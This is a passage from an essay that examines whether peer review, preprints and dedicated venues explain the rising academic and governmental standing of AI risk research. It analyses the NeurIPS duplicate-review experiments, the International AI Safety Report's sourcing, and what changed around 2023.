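But the critique of AI 2027 came after the scenario had been praised, and anyone who read only the scenario would have missed it. AI 2027 also attracted a determined critic because it was famous. Most forum posts don't attract one, whereas a journal referee reads even a paper that almost nobody has heard of. Authors who publish in a journal can get both kinds of criticism, since people can still criticize a paper after it is published.

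A second reply is that the rest of machine learning also relies on preprints. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow for research on the latest models.

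This is a good reason to post early, but a weaker reason never to submit for peer review. Many machine learning preprints are already under review, while forum posts usually aren't. Outsiders who look only for refereed work can therefore miss much of the AI risk literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of safety research, included only peer-reviewed papers. It acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

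### Two committees, the same papers

The third reply is that peer review is too inconsistent to deserve its authority. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS's two experiments with duplicate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the larger 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

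| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn after the first reviews | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts a share p of papers by lottery, so the two disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 22.7%, which gives 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. Counting 118 withdrawn papers as agreements makes the 2021 result look slightly better. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

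Few of the disagreements in 2021 were about plain errors. The chairs normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but they rejected four for what they considered fatal flaws, including one that a committee had chosen for special recognition. Many of the other disputed papers were borderline. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a rejection and an acceptance without special recognition count as agreement when at least one of the two decisions was close.

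The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One would have chosen 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other 25, but only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This matters to cross-field authors because hiring committees care most about the most selective venues.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They split each score into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared judgment of quality had a variance of 1.28 and the particular opinion 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores came from individual opinion. This split implies a correlation of 0.50 between the committees' scores, and the measured correlation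 was 0.55.

They also looked up citations seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but higher scores correlated with more citations among 680 rejected papers they traced to a later venue. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. The result is compatible with that of Card and DellaVigna, whose sample of economics papers included rejected ones.

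Acceptance is still informative. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected or that had been withdrawn. The experiments are a reason to trust an acceptance less, but they included no unreviewed work for comparison, so they give no reason to trust a forum post more. They also didn't test whether reviewers' comments improve papers.

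They also affect how authors should interpret rejection. If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference, it will be rejected five times in a row 24% of the time. A few rejections are therefore weak evidence that referees dislike AI risk as a subject. Cortes and Lawrence point out that inconsistency can help unusual papers, because some kinds of work would never get in if every committee had the same prejudice.

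Conferences may no longer need to duplicate papers to measure the noise in their decisions. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates this noise for ICLR from 2017 to 2025 using ordinary review records. With three reviewers per committee, its simulation reproduced the disagreement rate that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have had to decide how to use a literature that is only partly peer reviewed. After an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, they backed the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The second edition came out in February 2026.

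The International AI Safety Report cites both peer-reviewed and unreviewed sources. Its reference list puts an asterisk next to anything that an AI company published, and next to preprints if at least half of their authors work for such companies. A preprint by two university researchers and two OpenAI employees therefore gets an asterisk, but an unreviewed preprint from a non-profit such as METR, which tests AI models, doesn't.

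The asterisk therefore marks a possible conflict of interest and doesn't show whether a source passed peer review. Knowing about a possible conflict may be more useful to readers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Referees can't correct for this, because they see only the papers a company decides to submit.

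The experts finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results at the front of the report. If he had waited for a refereed paper, the report would have been out of date when it reached the governments it was meant to inform. The experts also published two shorter updates in late 2025, before the second edition.

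In effect, the experts check papers when they assemble the evidence, instead of when each paper first appears. A hundred people from different disciplines are better placed than two referees to judge a paper that combines economics with machine learning. But they have to cover the whole field, so they can't examine each source as closely as a good referee would.

The share of preprints in the reference list would be a useful measure of how far governments rely on unreviewed work, but someone would have to check whether each preprint later passed peer review. Researchers often cite the arXiv version of a paper that a conference later accepted, so a simple count would exaggerate that reliance.

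The report is strong evidence that official bodies now treat AI risk as a subject for research, but weaker evidence that they accept the field's more alarming conclusions. It also covers harms such as fraud and bias, and describes disagreements between experts about how likely a loss of control is. Its chair had already warned publicly about extreme risks, although governments chose the advisory panel.

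### What changed around 2023

Most of the improvement in AI risk research's academic standing came before the field had a recognised venue, which suggests that the lack of a venue was not the main reason for its low standing.

| Date | Events that could have raised the field's standing | New venues |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | | First AIES conference |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
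| March to May 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI; he and Bengio sign a statement on extinction risk | |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | |
| 2024 | | ICML's first position-paper track |
| 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | AAAI's first alignment track |
| October 2026 | | The Alignment Journal opens submissions |

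The rise in 2023 didn't require a dedicated journal. Publication in respectable venues had not been enough by itself. Chalmers' 2010 paper drew 26 responses in an established philosophy journal, and AIES accepted AI risk papers from 2018, but most academics still ignored the subject. But AIES has never specialised in AI risk, so this is weak evidence about what a dedicated journal might have done.

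Private money doesn't explain the timing very well either. Ahmed told Hendrix that she began her research in 2022 because she expected Bankman-Fried's fund to boost an already close-knit community. The fund collapsed with his company that November. She wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but found it larger than ever. Other donors remained, and earlier grants had already paid for training and organisations, so private money may have prepared the field for attention that came from elsewhere.

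*A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as several countries set up national institutes. That is too late to have started the change, though it probably helped to sustain it. The paper also finds that funding and research rarely coincide. Interpretability, for instance, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That comparison leaves out what companies such as Anthropic spend on their own interpretability teams.

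More capable models best explain why academics began to take AI risk more seriously. Ahmed calls the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt, but she told Overthink that it suddenly worried many sceptics on the edges of the community. More capable models also explain why several disciplines changed their minds at about the same time, whereas a new computer science journal would have had little effect on law professors. The share of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences rose steeply after 2023, and Salib found law faculties becoming more receptive in the same period.

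The senior scientists' statements probably mattered too, but they weren't a separate cause. Hinton said recent progress in language models had changed his mind. Journalists and ministers listened to him and Bengio because of their earlier work on neural networks, much of it published in ordinary peer-reviewed venues. AI risk research therefore got some of its standing from the academic system that many of its authors had avoided, which partly supports Thorstad's argument.

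Capable models don't explain why the AI risk community benefited more than others. Governments could have responded to ChatGPT mainly by funding research on bias or labour, and FAccT researchers asked for something like that in June 2023. Ahmed and colleagues help explain why that didn't happen. By then the AI risk community had organisations, donors and members in policy jobs, and had spent years preparing arguments about systems more powerful than any that existed.

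The timing can't show whether a good journal would have raised the field's standing sooner. If someone had founded one in 2005, academics might have taken AI risk seriously in 2015. The timing is also better evidence about governments than about universities. A minister can commission an assessment within months, but university departments hire slowly and often rely on lists of approved venues. The lack of a recognised journal therefore probably matters more for getting academic posts than it did for getting governments' attention.
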